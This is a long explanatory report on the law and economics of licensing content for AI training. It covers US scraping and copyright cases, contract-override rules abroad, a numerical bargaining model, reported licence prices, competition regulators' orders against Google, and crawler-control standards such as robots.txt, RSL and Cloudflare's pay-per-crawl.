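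The legal question was also narrower than the headlines implied. Reddit's *Motion to Remand* (2025) distinguishes *complete* preemption, where federal law takes over a field so thoroughly that a state claim counts as a federal one, from *ordinary* preemption, a defence that a company can raise in any court. Of the two, only complete preemption gets a case into federal court. Bright Data won with an ordinary preemption defence, which Anthropic remained free to raise in San Francisco.

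On 12 August, Anthropic and Reddit argued for nearly two hours before Judge Harold Kahn over Anthropic's demurrer, a request to dismiss claims even if the alleged facts are true, according to Daily Journal's *Reddit, Anthropic clash over copyright preemption at demurrer hearing* (2026). In *Reddit, Anthropic clash over whether copyright law bars Calif. scraping suit*, Miller (2026) thought the judge seemed receptive to Reddit's privacy argument, though he gave no sign of how he would rule. No decision was public by early December 2026.

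Reddit's privacy argument fits the exception in *Bright Data*, and its claim about server strain fits the part of X's case that survived. Its complaint that Anthropic used posts commercially is more vulnerable to preemption. Reddit sells the same posts to Google and OpenAI for the same purpose, so a judge could see that part of the case as a dispute over an unpaid licence fee for copying.

Other judges have disagreed with part of Judge Thompson's reasoning. In December 2025, Judge Sidney Stein held in *Ziff Davis v. OpenAI* that copyright law preempts claims of unjust enrichment from training, as Barry Sookman (2025) reports. In July 2026, another New York judge reached the same result in Reddit's suit against SerpApi and Perplexity. He held that bypassing technical protections did not add an extra element to Reddit's unjust enrichment claim, nearly the opposite of what Judge Thompson had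 decided.

### Getting round a technical barrier

Reddit's main claims against SerpApi and Perplexity rest on section 1201 of the 1998 Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). That section forbids *circumvention*, meaning getting round a technical measure that controls access to copyrighted work, and it forbids selling tools for doing so. SerpApi allegedly supplied the scraping tool that Perplexity used. Anyone injured by a violation may sue, so Reddit doesn't need to own the posts. None of its claims depends on either company having agreed to anything.

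The barrier in this case is SearchGuard, which Google uses to separate people from automated programs, partly by setting puzzles. SerpApi allegedly got past it with proxy servers and software that imitates a human visitor. The defendants argued that SearchGuard can't control access to pages that any person can open. Judge Paul Engelmayer rejected this argument in his ruling of 31 July 2026, comparing SearchGuard to a door with facial recognition that opens for residents but not for other visitors, Loeb & Loeb report. He also rejected the argument that snippets are always too short for copyright, reasoning that the rule against protecting short phrases applies to names and slogans of a few words.

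Reddit had to show that SearchGuard worked with the copyright owners' authority. Reddit relied on its user agreement, in which people who post give it certain rights, and on its contract with Google, which restricts use of the posts and requires Google to protect them. Judge Engelmayer found this enough at the pleading stage. Law360's *Google's Copyright Claims Over Scraping Tossed, For Now* reports that Google's own suit against SerpApi had been dismissed earlier that month because Google hadn't plausibly alleged such authority. The judge in that case left Google free to refile.

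internetcases' *Reddit DMCA anticircumvention decision strengthens the value of structured data licensing* advises businesses to write access rights and security duties into their licences. A publisher might require a search company to block automated copying of its articles and state that it authorises the barrier. Perplexity isn't a party to Reddit's contract with Google and owes nothing under it, yet the contract's terms helped Reddit's claim against Perplexity survive. This is an important exception to the usual limits of privity, though it only works where somebody builds a real barrier. In the *Ziff Davis* case, Judge Stein held that ignoring a site's written instructions to crawlers isn't circumvention.

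Judge Engelmayer dismissed one DMCA claim because SearchGuard controls who can access content but not what they do with it afterwards, and he dismissed the unjust enrichment and unfair competition claims as preempted. Appeals courts disagree on whether a plaintiff must connect the circumvention to copyright infringement, and he left that question open because he thought Reddit had alleged a connection. If no connection is required, a company could have a strong fair use argument and still be liable for bypassing SearchGuard.

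SerpApi (2026) renews the objection that Reddit is charging for its users' posts. Masnick (2026), in *Judge Rejects Google's Attempt To DMCA Its Way Out Of Being Scraped*, adds that charging for access shuts out ordinary users as well as AI companies. Judge Engelmayer, however, gave weight to Reddit users' ability to delete their posts. A scraper's copy could preserve a post about addiction after the user had deleted it.

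The case had not reached trial by late 2026. In November, Perplexity stopped trying to have the law firm Proskauer defend it after Reddit objected that the firm had previously represented Reddit, according to Law360's *Proskauer Won't Rep Perplexity In Reddit Data-Scraping Suit*.

### Laws that make restrictive terms void

American law has no general rule on whether a contract may take away fair use, so judges decide the question under preemption doctrine. The European Union, Britain and Singapore have *contract override* rules in their copyright statutes, which make terms unenforceable if they block certain kinds of text and data mining. These rules protect very different groups of users.

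| Law | Who can mine despite the contract | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| EU copyright directive, 2019 (Articles 3 and 7) | Research organisations and cultural heritage institutions | Scientific research; lawful access |
| UK copyright act, section 29A (since 2014) | Anyone doing non-commercial research | Lawful access; no passing on the copies without permission |
| Singapore Copyright Act 2021 (sections 187 and 244) | Anyone, including companies | Lawful access; copies only for computational data analysis |

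Suppose a newspaper's subscription terms ban AI training. A university in Paris with a subscription could ignore the ban and mine the archive for research. A doctoral student in Leeds could do the same for non-commercial research. An AI company in Singapore could train a commercial model on the archive, because Singapore's definition of data analysis includes using works as examples to improve a computer program. Its French office could not rely on the EU rule that overrides such bans, because that rule doesn't cover commercial mining.

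In the EU, website terms can also have an effect even if nobody has agreed to them. The directive's preamble lists a site's terms and conditions among the ways to opt out of commercial mining, provided they are machine-readable. In December 2025, a Hamburg appeals court interpreted that condition strictly. A photographer had sued LAION, a German non-profit that compiles image datasets for AI, and relied on an agency's terms that banned bots in ordinary English. The court wasn't persuaded that software could have read such a ban in 2021, when LAION copied the photograph. That argument should get weaker as software gets better at reading prose.

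The override rules leave owners with considerable power. They all require lawful access, so a newspaper can charge any price for a subscription or refuse to sell one. The Singaporean act gives bypassing a paywall as an example of unlawful access. Under that act, an owner cannot defeat the exception with a term that the act voids, but a ban on bots that protects an overloaded server is harder to classify. EU owners may also take measures to protect the security of their networks, if those measures go no further than necessary.

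None of the three rules helps much with grounding. A Singaporean company may copy an article to analyse it, but may not use that copy for another purpose, such as showing long extracts to a customer. The exceptions are also territorial, so Singapore's doesn't excuse copying onto a server in Virginia. The British government consulted in 2024 on a wider exception for commercial training but had backed away from its proposal by March 2026.

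### Private copyright or conditions of entry

The objection to strong website terms is that they give owners the benefits of copyright without its limits. Copyright expires, leaves facts free, and allows fair use for purposes such as criticism and research, but a website's standard terms can forbid these uses indefinitely. In ProCD v. Zeidenberg, the court reasoned that a contract binds only its parties, so a stranger who found ProCD's disc in the street would not be bound by its license. That was persuasive for telephone listings, but it is less so when the only copy of a discussion is behind a login page, because the contract then binds practically everyone who reads it.

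Owners reply that they are setting conditions for entering their property. In its motion, Reddit compared Anthropic's conduct to taking books from a bookstore, arguing that whether a company may train on lawfully acquired books is a separate question from whether it may steal them. The comparison works well for a crawler that ignores rate limits and slows the site for everyone else, but less well for posts that any visitor may read for free, because copying a post doesn't remove it from Reddit.

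Owners also need to be able to impose some conditions in order to publish at all. A newspaper that couldn't stop subscribers from reselling its archive would charge every subscriber more or keep the archive offline. Contract also protects owners less than copyright in one respect, because they normally have to prove their loss and can't claim the statutory damages available for copyright infringement, which can reach $150,000 per work if the copying is wilful.

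The better approach separates terms about access from terms about what people may do with the information afterwards. A limit of one request a second, a duty to remove deleted posts and a ban on sharing passwords all protect interests that copyright doesn't cover, and courts should enforce them even against a company with a good fair use defence. A term that forbids anyone to use the facts in a news story should have to meet a much higher standard, particularly if nobody can negotiate it. The case for enforcing the same restriction is stronger when two companies bargained over it, as publishers and AI developers do in their large deals, because the publisher gave something in return and the developer could have refused.

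The distinction between restricting access and restricting use is hard to apply. A newspaper that wants to forbid training can redraft its term to read "no automated access for the purpose of training". The term now sets a condition on access, but its purpose is the same, and so is its effect on an AI company that would read the page only once. Reddit's agreement contains both kinds of restriction, and Judge Kahn will have to decide how much of it governs access.

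## Bargaining power and the price of a licence

Court rulings affect the price of a licence even when neither side sues, because each side compares the deal on offer with its *outside option*, meaning what it could expect without a deal. A publisher's outside option is often to sue, and an AI company's is to use copied text without permission and defend itself in court.

### A negotiation in numbers

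Suppose a newspaper and an AI company are negotiating a single fee, and the company will copy the articles with or without a deal. If the talks fail, the newspaper sues. It has a probability *p* of winning an award of *L*, and each side spends *k* on lawyers whoever wins. A deal would give the company benefits worth *v* that copying can't, such as a reliable feed of new stories. The deal would cost the newspaper *c* in lost sales, because some subscribers would switch to the AI's answers.

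Without a deal, the company expects to lose *pL + k*. It would pay that much to avoid the lawsuit and a further *v* for the access, so its limit is *v + pL + k*. The newspaper expects to gain *pL − k* by suing and to lose *c* in sales if it makes a deal, so it accepts no less than *pL − k + c*.

Take *L* = 100, *v* = 10, *k* = 8 and *c* = 4, all in millions of dollars. These figures are invented, but the legal costs are realistic. *The New York Times* reported spending $10.8 million on its generative AI litigation in 2024.

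| | *p* = 0.3 | *p* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Least the newspaper accepts | 30 − 8 + 4 = 26 | 50 − 8 + 4 = 46 |
| Most the company pays | 10 + 30 + 8 = 48 | 10 + 50 + 8 = 68 |
| Midpoint | 37 | 57 |

If the two sides split the difference, the fee is *pL + (v + c)/2*. At *p* = 0.3, $30 million of the $37 million fee pays for the newspaper's legal claim, and the other $7 million pays for access and lost sales. A ruling that raised the newspaper's chance of winning by ten percentage points would add $10 million to the fee.

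The gap between the two limits is *v + 2k − c*, or $22 million, at either probability. If both sides agree about the odds, a favourable ruling therefore raises the price of this licence without making a deal more likely. Talks can fail when the two sides disagree. A newspaper that puts its chances at 50% won't take less than $46 million, and a company that puts them at 25% won't pay more than $43 million. With a claim of $1 billion and the other figures unchanged, a disagreement of just over two percentage points would prevent a deal. That may be part of the reason the *Times*, which has one of the largest claims, has been in court with OpenAI since 2023.

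A small publisher can't make the same threat. If *L* is 0.5, it would spend $8 million to pursue an award worth $150,000 on average. The company knows this and won't pay anything to avoid a lawsuit. The range of possible fees then shrinks to between *c* and *v*, both of which are small for a small publisher. If its feed were worth $100,000 to the company and the licence cost the publisher $40,000 in sales, the fee would fall between those amounts. If *c* were larger than *v*, there would be no deal.

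If a publisher has a 30% chance of winning, suing pays only for claims above about $27 million. A favourable ruling that raises the chance to 50% lowers that threshold to $16 million, and fees rise most in percentage terms for publishers with claims just under the old threshold. With the same *v* and *c*, the midpoint for a publisher with a $20 million claim would rise from $7 million to $17 million.

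The company can also do without the newspaper, an option not included in these sums. A company won't pay $48 million for articles worth $5 million to it if it can stop using them. But one that has already copied an archive can't escape liability by stopping now. Publishers therefore have more bargaining power over past copying than over future stories that a dozen rivals will also report.

### What the courts have done to the odds

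In June 2025, two California judges ruled for AI companies on training. Judge William Alsup held in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that training on books was fair use, and two days later Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta*. Neither ruling reduced *p* to zero. Alsup refused to excuse Anthropic for downloading pirated books to keep in a permanent library. Chhabria said Meta had won because the plaintiffs offered too little evidence of harm to their market, and he expected unlicensed training to be unlawful in many other cases.

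Anthropic then settled with the authors for $1.5 billion, and the court approved the settlement in July 2026, according to Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*. Alsup had already decided the training question in Anthropic's favour, so the company was paying for the pirated copies. Mills therefore overstates the settlement's significance by calling it a benchmark for developers who train on unlicensed material.

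The settlement covered roughly 480,000 books, at about $3,000 each. At statutory damages of $750 to $150,000 a book, a trial could have cost Anthropic between $360 million and $72 billion. It paid about four times the minimum and 2% of the maximum. In the model, *p* was close to 1 for the piracy claim and *L* was unknown. The authors were able to sue because they did so as a class and shared lawyers. Hardly any of them could have afforded to sue alone to recover $3,000.

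The ruling of 29 September 2026 in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* shifted the odds in publishers' favour. It was the first decision by a US appeals court on AI training, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters’ Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026). Ross wanted a search engine that would answer plain-language legal questions with passages from judgments. A contractor wrote about 25,000 memos to train it, each with a question and several passages graded from "great" to "irrelevant". The contractor took thousands of the questions from Westlaw's *headnotes*, the short statements of legal points that Thomson Reuters' editors write above each case. The trial judge found that Ross had infringed copyright in 2,243 headnotes.

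The Third Circuit, the appeals court in Philadelphia, agreed that the headnotes were original enough for copyright and that Ross's use was not fair. Judge Montgomery-Reeves, who wrote the opinion, stressed that Ross aimed to compete directly with Westlaw by using the headnotes for a very similar purpose. Ross had compared its prices with Westlaw's in its advertising, and some law firms had switched to Ross.

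Thomson Reuters had refused to sell Ross a licence, according to Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*. The model gives a possible reason. No price suits both sides when *c* exceeds *v + 2k*, and a product built to take Westlaw's subscribers makes *c* very large. The case also qualifies Jing's argument that owners have little reason to sue startups with no cash, because Thomson Reuters could remove a competitor by suing, and did.

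Commentators dispute how far the ruling raises *p* for a newspaper. Kevin Madigan of the Copyright Alliance, which represents rightsholders, argues that it should worry the makers of generative AI (*Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, 2026). *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (Authors Alliance, 2026) calls the decision a disservice to fair use. Mills goes furthest and reads the decision as ruling out fair use wherever a licensing market exists or is emerging, but the judges mention only originality, direct competition and similar purpose when they summarize their reasons.

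The narrower reading seems right. Ross's system wrote nothing and returned only passages from existing judgments. According to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, the court stressed that this was not a generative AI case, though copyright lawyers expect others to test its reasoning almost immediately. The decision binds federal trial courts in Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, while most of the large suits against AI companies are in New York and California. It should help copyright owners most where an AI product does the same job as the source, as when a chatbot trained on a recipe site hands out recipes, and should help novelists less.

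### Counting the lost fee as harm

Copyright owners say that unlicensed training harms the market for their work, which counts against fair use, because the AI company should have paid for a licence. This argument is circular. Any unpaid use costs the owner a fee if the owner was entitled to one, and the court is trying to decide whether the owner was. By the same reasoning, a critic who quotes two lines of a poem harms the poet's market, since the poet could have charged for the quotation.

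American courts have tried to avoid this circularity by counting only some markets. In *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), a case about scientists who photocopied journal articles, the Second Circuit considered only "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed markets". Publishers already sold photocopying licences through the Copyright Clearance Center, so Texaco lost on this point.

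Judges in the AI cases have split over whether to count lost fees for training licences. Alsup and Chhabria refused to count them. The trial judge in the Ross case did, and faulted Ross for failing to show that no potential market for training data existed, as Skadden's *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case* (2025) explains. Sag (2025) observes in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)* that market harm carried substantial weight in that decision.

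On appeal, Thomson Reuters (2025) argued that Ross had damaged its market for training material as well as its subscriptions. The AI Coalition for Data Integrity said in a supporting brief that the market for training data was already established. Ross answered that nobody else had ever used headnotes to train AI. Thomson Reuters replied that Ross itself had paid a contractor for the memos after being refused a licence. That shows the material was worth money to at least one buyer, though one refused buyer is weak evidence of a market.

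The licensing boom gives owners better evidence than Thomson Reuters had that companies pay for permission to train, but the model suggests treating it with caution. In the $37 million deal above, $30 million goes toward avoiding litigation. A judge who treated the whole fee as payment for permission would mostly be measuring how likely the parties thought the newspaper was to win. If that judge then ruled for owners, *p* would rise, the next fee would be higher, and the next judge would have what looked like even stronger evidence.

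Some deals plainly include such a payment. Jia and colleagues mark four of their 73 public data deals as connected with litigation, and Tobitt reports that the Brazilian newspaper *Folha* settled its suit against OpenAI by signing a commercial agreement with the company. Better evidence of a market would come from buyers who face no legal risk, such as a company that pays for training data from a seller whose work it has never copied.

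### Reported prices

Most of the public prices are for large publishers. *The Economics of AI Training Data* gives the prices for HarperCollins and Dotdash Meredith, the magazine group behind *People*, and Tobitt gives the price of News Corp's second deal. Wiley and Informa, which owns the academic publisher Taylor & Francis, disclosed their licensing income to investors. *The Wall Street Journal* reported what Amazon pays *The New York Times*.

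| Seller and buyer | Date | Reported price |
|---|---|---|
| News Corp, OpenAI | May 2024 | Over $250 million across five years, partly in software credits |
| Dotdash Meredith, OpenAI | 2024 | $16 million a year |
| Wiley, unnamed company | 2024 | $23 million for one batch of older books |
| Taylor & Francis, Microsoft and another buyer | 2024 | Over $75 million expected in the year |
| HarperCollins, Microsoft | November 2024 | $5,000 a title for three years, half to the author |
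| *New York Times*, Amazon | 2025 | $20–25 million a year |
| News Corp, Meta | 2026 | Up to $50 million a year |

These prices are hard to compare because they cover different things. Wiley licensed a fixed set of books, while News Corp provides a stream of news. News Corp also took part of OpenAI's fee in credits, which are worth their face value only if News Corp would otherwise have bought that much AI. Even large fees are small beside the sellers' other income. For example, $25 million is about 1% of the *Times*'s 2024 revenue.

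The HarperCollins price, $5,000 a title for three years of permitted use, is the easiest to interpret. The Anthropic settlement came to about $3,000 a book for past copying. The two figures are close, but HarperCollins agreed its price about ten months earlier, so it can't have based that price on the settlement. Other sellers also charge by the unit, at €0.30 to €2 a track for music and $1 to $4 a minute for video.

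Jia and colleagues could find no price for 57 of their 73 licensing deals, and the disclosed amounts total $677.3 million. OpenAI was the buyer in 24 of the 73, so it has seen far more contracts than any publisher it negotiates with. Some sellers now tie the fee to use, as Reach does in its deal with Amazon, which makes it less important to guess the right price at the start.

In AdNews' *AI licensing isn't a life raft for the publishing industry* (2026), Scott Purcell, co-founder of the Australian lifestyle site Man of Many, said boards are mistaking News Corp's deal, an outlier, for the market rate. He cited a count of roughly $3 billion across some 50 publisher deals since 2023, most of it going to a few dozen global brands. He said "the AI labs aren't calling" and that a mid-sized independent publisher could hope for the low hundreds of thousands of dollars a year at best.

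Purcell then calculated what a scraped copy of his own archive would cost. Bright Data sells scraped news articles from $250 per 100,000 records, so the site's 10,000 articles, which cost millions to produce, would come to about $25. He argues that the price of a licence starts from the cost of the nearest substitute, and that American courts have found the scraping legal.

That overstates the law, because a newspaper that owns its articles can sue for copyright infringement, which Meta and X could not do. But for a publisher too small to sue, the $25 is a fair guide to what a scraped archive will sell for. Purcell's response is to sell today's articles instead, for recurring payments, and to concentrate on original reporting and product tests that a scraper can't find anywhere else. In the model, this is a way to raise *v* when the publisher can't raise *pL*.

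### The click-through advantage that disappeared

Publishers hoped that deals would bring readers as well as money. Brookings' *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* (2026), which summarises a report for the Open Markets Institute, says that publishers with direct AI deals initially had a substantial advantage in click-through, the rate at which people follow links from AI products to a publisher's site. By the last quarter of 2025 this advantage had almost disappeared, while click-through rates from AI systems fell six-fold.

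The commentary doesn't give the rates, name the dataset or explain how the researchers counted clicks, so the finding is hard to weigh. It also says that publishers without deals still had lower rates, although theirs fell by a smaller proportion, which left publishers with deals only a very small advantage. Publishers with deals tend to be famous, and people may be more likely to click on *The Washington Post* than on a site they've never heard of, so the early advantage may have come partly from their brands. The institute campaigns against monopolies, but the decline it reports is consistent with the small share of users who say they click source links.

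Falling click-through probably doesn't raise the price of a licence, because *c* counts only the sales a newspaper loses by signing. If readers stop clicking whether or not it signs, the loss doesn't affect the fee. Signing leaves the newspaper no worse off, but the fee doesn't compensate it for those lost readers. Publishers who accepted a lower fee in 2024 because they expected visits in return have fared worst, especially if they signed for five years.

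### Google's crawler and the regulators

Google has needed to pay less than other AI companies because it already had access to publishers' articles. It uses what its search crawler collects for AI Overviews, the summaries it puts above the links, and for AI Mode, its conversational search. For years, a publisher that kept its articles out of them risked its place in the search results. Google handles more than 90% of general searches in Britain (CMA, *Improving the way Google delivers search services in the UK*, 2026), so hardly any publisher could do without it. *Great Disappearance Acts* (Friedmann, 2026) cites an analysis in which ten large technology publications lost between 30% and 90% of their Google traffic.

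In the model, Google already gets *v* without paying, and *c* is zero because the newspaper has already lost the sales. The lawsuit is the only remaining reason for Google to pay. With *p* = 0.3, the fee would lie between $22 million and $38 million for the large newspaper, while the small publisher has nothing left to charge for.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority tried to change this on 3 June 2026. It ordered Google to let publishers keep their content out of AI features in search and refuse its use for fine-tuning AI models. Google must also credit publishers with clear links in AI results. It has until early March 2027 to comply. Google told the regulator that controls for single pages will take the full nine months, according to PPC Land's *UK regulator forces Google to give publishers AI opt-out rights today*.

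A second order, the CMA's *Google search fair ranking conduct requirement* (2026), followed two weeks later. Google must rank results by objective and non-discriminatory criteria, including in its AI features. An opt-out would be useless to publishers if Google could quietly demote their sites for using it.

The CMA didn't order Google to pay anyone. Its theory is that publishers who can opt out will be able to negotiate. In a 13 July letter to a House of Lords committee, published by the UK Parliament, CMA chief executive Sarah Cardell wrote that the regulator was ready to work on payment for content if the opt-out didn't secure a fair exchange.

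The opt-out restores a publisher's *v* only if Google's summaries would be worse without its content. If a newspaper withdraws its report of a football match, it loses its link in the summary, and Google writes the same summary from other reports. The threat to opt out is more credible from a site with reporting nobody else has, or from many publishers acting together.

The European Union has not reached a decision on the same problem. In December 2025 the Commission opened an investigation into Google's use of publishers' content. Google announced an opt-out on the day of the British order and plans to offer it worldwide. In July the Commission asked publishers in a questionnaire whether they would use it, according to The Express Tribune's *EU antitrust regulators quiz publishers on Google's AI search opt-out* (2026). Their answers could determine whether Google's offer is enough to avoid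 a fine.

Five French publishers' and online trade groups filed a further complaint on 29 October, three months after AI Overviews reached France, objecting that publishers have no effective control over the use of their content. Rijo (2026), in *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews*, notes that the groups published no traffic figures, so outsiders can't judge their evidence. The investigation was still open at that point and could end in binding changes or a fine of up to 10% of Google's worldwide revenue.

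In *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.7.2026* (2026), the European Commission found that Google Search ranks Google's own services, such as flight and hotel search, above those of rivals. It fined Google €460 million, but Rijo (2026) points out in *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision* that the decision doesn't cover AI Overviews.

### Control or money

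A strong bargaining position doesn't automatically give a publisher more control over what an AI company does with its work. Suppose the large newspaper wants to add a ban on training to its $37 million deal. The ban is worth $6 million to the newspaper and would cost the company $3 million. The newspaper's minimum price falls to $20 million, the company's maximum falls to $45 million, and the midpoint falls to $32.5 million. The newspaper in effect pays $4.5 million for the ban, and both sides are $1.5 million better off.

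If the ban would cost the company $9 million, the newspaper is better off leaving it out and taking the cash. Neither result changes if *p* goes from 0.3 to 0.5. The newspaper's legal strength sets the size of the fee, but the contract includes the ban only if it is worth more to the newspaper than it costs the company. This may be why the *Times* let Amazon train on its articles for a high enough fee while it was suing OpenAI for training on them without permission.

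A restriction is worth less to a publisher that can't check whether it is followed. If the newspaper thinks there is an even chance that the company will secretly ignore the ban, the ban is worth only $3 million to it, while an honest company still bears the full cost, so there is nothing to gain from including it. Publishers are therefore likely to get word limits and links, which are easy to check, more often than deletion duties and training bans. An honest company that wants to pay less could offer an audit, because a ban the publisher can verify is worth a bigger discount.

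The record labels had unusually good reasons to accept less money in exchange for control. Limits on downloads were worth a great deal to Universal and Warner, and the labels could check for themselves whether the download button still worked. Suno and Udio were also startups facing claims far larger than they could easily pay. A company short of cash can settle part of a claim by accepting limits on its product, and a label may prefer those limits to an award it would never collect.

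Small publishers rarely negotiate special clauses, because an AI company has little reason to have its lawyers draft one for a licence worth $70,000. It offers standard terms instead. The publisher can still refuse access, but Purcell cites an analysis in which publishers that blocked all AI crawlers lost around 23% of their visits, while the scrapers that ignore such blocks carried on copying. He recommends blocking the crawlers that collect training data and admitting those that fetch articles for answers that credit the source. That works only as long as the companies keep the two kinds of crawler separate.

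## Collective licences, marketplaces and machine-readable terms

Publishers who take Purcell's advice to block some crawlers and admit others usually do it with *robots.txt*, a short text file at a fixed address on a website. It lists crawlers by name and the parts of the site each may fetch. The IETF, which sets technical standards for the internet, adopted the format formally in 2022, according to Quinn (2025). A newspaper that wanted to shut out OpenAI's training crawler and admit every other program would write:

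```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Allow: /
```

A cooperative crawler reads the newspaper's robots.txt file before fetching anything else and leaves if the file blocks it by name, but nothing compels it to do so. The web server sends the same pages to a program that skips the file or gives a false name, and on Judge Stein's reading, ignoring the file isn't circumvention.

For *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, the IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, checked the robots.txt files of about 500 publishers' sites for blocks on 63 crawlers. Half the sites blocked none. Of all the sites, 38% blocked OpenAI's training crawler, 25% blocked the program that fetches a page when somebody asks ChatGPT about it, and 1% blocked Microsoft's search crawler. Publishers seem to mind AI training on their pages more than AI fetching them to answer a question, and hardly any seem willing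 to risk losing search traffic. They have to list every crawler separately, so they leave gaps. About 14% of the sites that blocked OpenAI's training crawler still allowed Anthropic's.

Press Gazette's *Eight in ten of world's biggest news websites now block AI training* reports that 81% of leading American news sites and 77% of British ones block AI training. But robots.txt can only let a program in or keep it out. Publishers can refuse Gemini by blocking Google-Extended, a separate name Google provides for this purpose, but that doesn't keep their articles out of AI Overviews.

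### Terms that a program can read

Really Simple Licensing (RSL) lets a publisher state permitted uses as well as permitted visitors. The publisher adds a line to robots.txt giving the address of a licence file, which a crawler should read before it copies anything. RSL Technical Steering Committee's *Really Simple Licensing (RSL) 1.0 Specification* (2025) sets out the vocabulary. A licence might contain these lines:

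```
<license>
  <permits type="usage">search ai-input</permits>
  <payment type="use"/>
</license>
```

"Search" covers links and short excerpts, and "ai-input" covers grounding and AI search summaries. By naming only those two uses, the publisher forbids all others, including training. The payment line sets a fee for each time the content contributes to an AI answer. A publisher can instead charge per crawl or per training use, sell a subscription, or ask only for credit and a link.

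The standard treats a licence without a payment line as free, so a publisher who permits training but forgets that line has licensed training for nothing. If the file both permits and prohibits the same use of the same pages, the prohibition applies. A crawler's operator must check the terms again every 30 days unless the publisher sets another period.

RSL's terms are also much less specific than a negotiated clause. The vocabulary has no terms for a 75-word limit, a 30-day storage period or an agent's memory. A publisher can link to fuller terms in ordinary prose, but then the crawler has to interpret that prose, which is the problem the standard was meant to solve.

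Under an optional part of the standard, a crawler must get a token from a licence server and send it with every request, and the publisher's server refuses requests without one. RSL Collective's *Authenticating Web Crawlers* explains that this is necessary because many crawlers ignore robots.txt or impersonate better-known ones. Without the token check, an RSL file mostly helps in court, where it can serve as a machine-readable opt-out in the EU and, in an American contract case, as evidence that the crawler's operator knew the terms.

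Many publishers have endorsed RSL, but few seem to use it. RSL Technical Steering Committee's *RSL AI Licensing 1.0 Now an Official Industry Standard with New Capabilities* (2025) counted more than 1,500 supporting organisations, but IPTC's *RSL — License* found the licence line in the robots.txt of only two of 502 publishers, *Bild* and *The Guardian*. Actual use is probably higher, because the IPTC's sample is worldwide while many of RSL's supporters are American, and a site can attach an RSL licence in other ways. Cloudflare's rival signal, which lets a site allow or refuse search, AI input and training, appeared on 21 of the 502 sites, according to IPTC's *robots.txt — Content-Signal*.

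### One request, from crawler to payment

Cloudflare can enforce a publisher's terms because its servers stand between the publisher's site and visitors. In July 2025 it began a private test of *pay per crawl*, which lets a site owner admit a crawler free, charge it or block it (PPC Land, *Cloudflare launches pay per crawl to monetize AI content access*).

Suppose a crawler requests the *Courier*'s story about the leaking tank, and the *Courier* charges one cent a page. Cloudflare withholds the story and returns code 402, "Payment Required", with the price. The crawler then repeats the request, stating the price it will pay. If that matches the *Courier*'s price, Cloudflare sends the story and a note that it has charged one cent. Otherwise, the crawler gets another 402 and an error message. Cloudflare's *Crawl pages* advises crawler operators to save the notes to track their bills. Cloudflare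 collects the money and pays the publisher.

At one cent a page, crawling the 10,000 articles on Purcell's site would cost $100, four times what he calculated for a scraped copy. A company willing to use scraped articles would therefore buy the copy, unless it needed today's articles.

Paying per crawl also fits grounding badly, because a company could fetch the story once for a cent, keep it and use it in 50,000 answers. Cloudflare's *Pay Per Use* (2026) announced a test of a different system on 30 September, in which AI companies report when they use publishers' content and Cloudflare handles the billing and payouts. This is closer to what publishers want to charge for, but it relies on AI companies to count their own use, whereas Cloudflare can count crawls itself because it sees every request.

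A third product, the Monetization Gateway, lets owners charge for datasets and software tools as well as pages. Lohe (2026, *Announcing the Monetization Gateway*) said the charges would settle in stablecoins, digital tokens that track the value of an ordinary currency. The gateway was still in a closed test in October (Southern 2026, *Cloudflare Moves Monetization Gateway & Pay Per Use Into Beta*).

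There is little public record of payouts from these systems. Cloudflare said in December 2025 that its customers' sites were returning more than a billion 402 responses a day. A 402 response is a demand for payment, so the figure doesn't show how many crawlers paid.

Small publishers may gain more from a change in Cloudflare's default settings. *Cloudflare gives AI crawlers a September deadline to pay up* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Cloudflare would block training crawlers on pages with advertising from 15 September unless the owner chose otherwise. A local paper with no technical staff would get this block without changing any settings.

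### What marketplaces sell and what they keep

A marketplace, such as TollBit, brings together many sellers, who usually set their own prices. Microsoft's marketplace lets buyers pick content piece by piece. The Associated Press, which has joined it, told Digiday that it was "still experimental". The News/Media Alliance, an American trade body, has instead negotiated template agreements with the AI companies Bria and ProRata that small members can sign, and Bria pays according to how often it uses their content, Digiday reported.

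ProRata pays publishers for content and runs the AI product that uses it. Its search box appears on publishers' own pages and answers questions from licensed articles, with advertising beside the answer. ProRata works out how much of each answer came from each publisher and shares half the advertising revenue in those proportions. If an answer earned 10 cents and a magazine supplied 40% of its content, the magazine would get 2 cents. ProRata told the Reuters Institute that it had agreements covering almost 1,500 publications and that more than 150 had installed the search box.

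Intermediaries' fees are hard to compare. News/Media Alliance's *AI Licensing 101 Handout* (2025) gives 10% as an example of what an agent charges for licensing on a publisher's behalf. ProRata keeps 50%, but it also pays to run the service, so its share is closer to a retailer's margin than to an agent's commission. Brookings warns that intermediaries' fees are becoming fixed and will be hard to change, but gives no figures for TollBit or Microsoft. A publisher choosing between them would need to know the percentage and what it is a percentage of.

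### The collective licence that Yahoo joined

A *collective licence* covers the works of many owners in one contract. An AI company pays one fee to the body that runs the licence, and that body divides the money among the owners. In music, societies such as ASCAP have long done this for songwriters. Chambers' *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026* (2026) describes collective licensing in publishing as an effective way to manage the reuse of small portions of works. That suits AI answers better than training, which usually involves copying whole articles.

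The Internet Licensing Collective (ILC), a non-profit formerly named the RSL Collective, launched on 12 November 2026 with more than 3,000 media brands and publishing platforms. Its first customer is Yahoo Scout, as Schwartz (2026) reports in *The Internet Licensing Collective Pays Publisher For AI Usage*. Yahoo released Scout, an AI answer engine, in the United States in January. It runs mainly on Anthropic's Claude and finds web pages through a Microsoft Bing service, according to Axios' *Yahoo launches AI answer engine, Scout* (2026).

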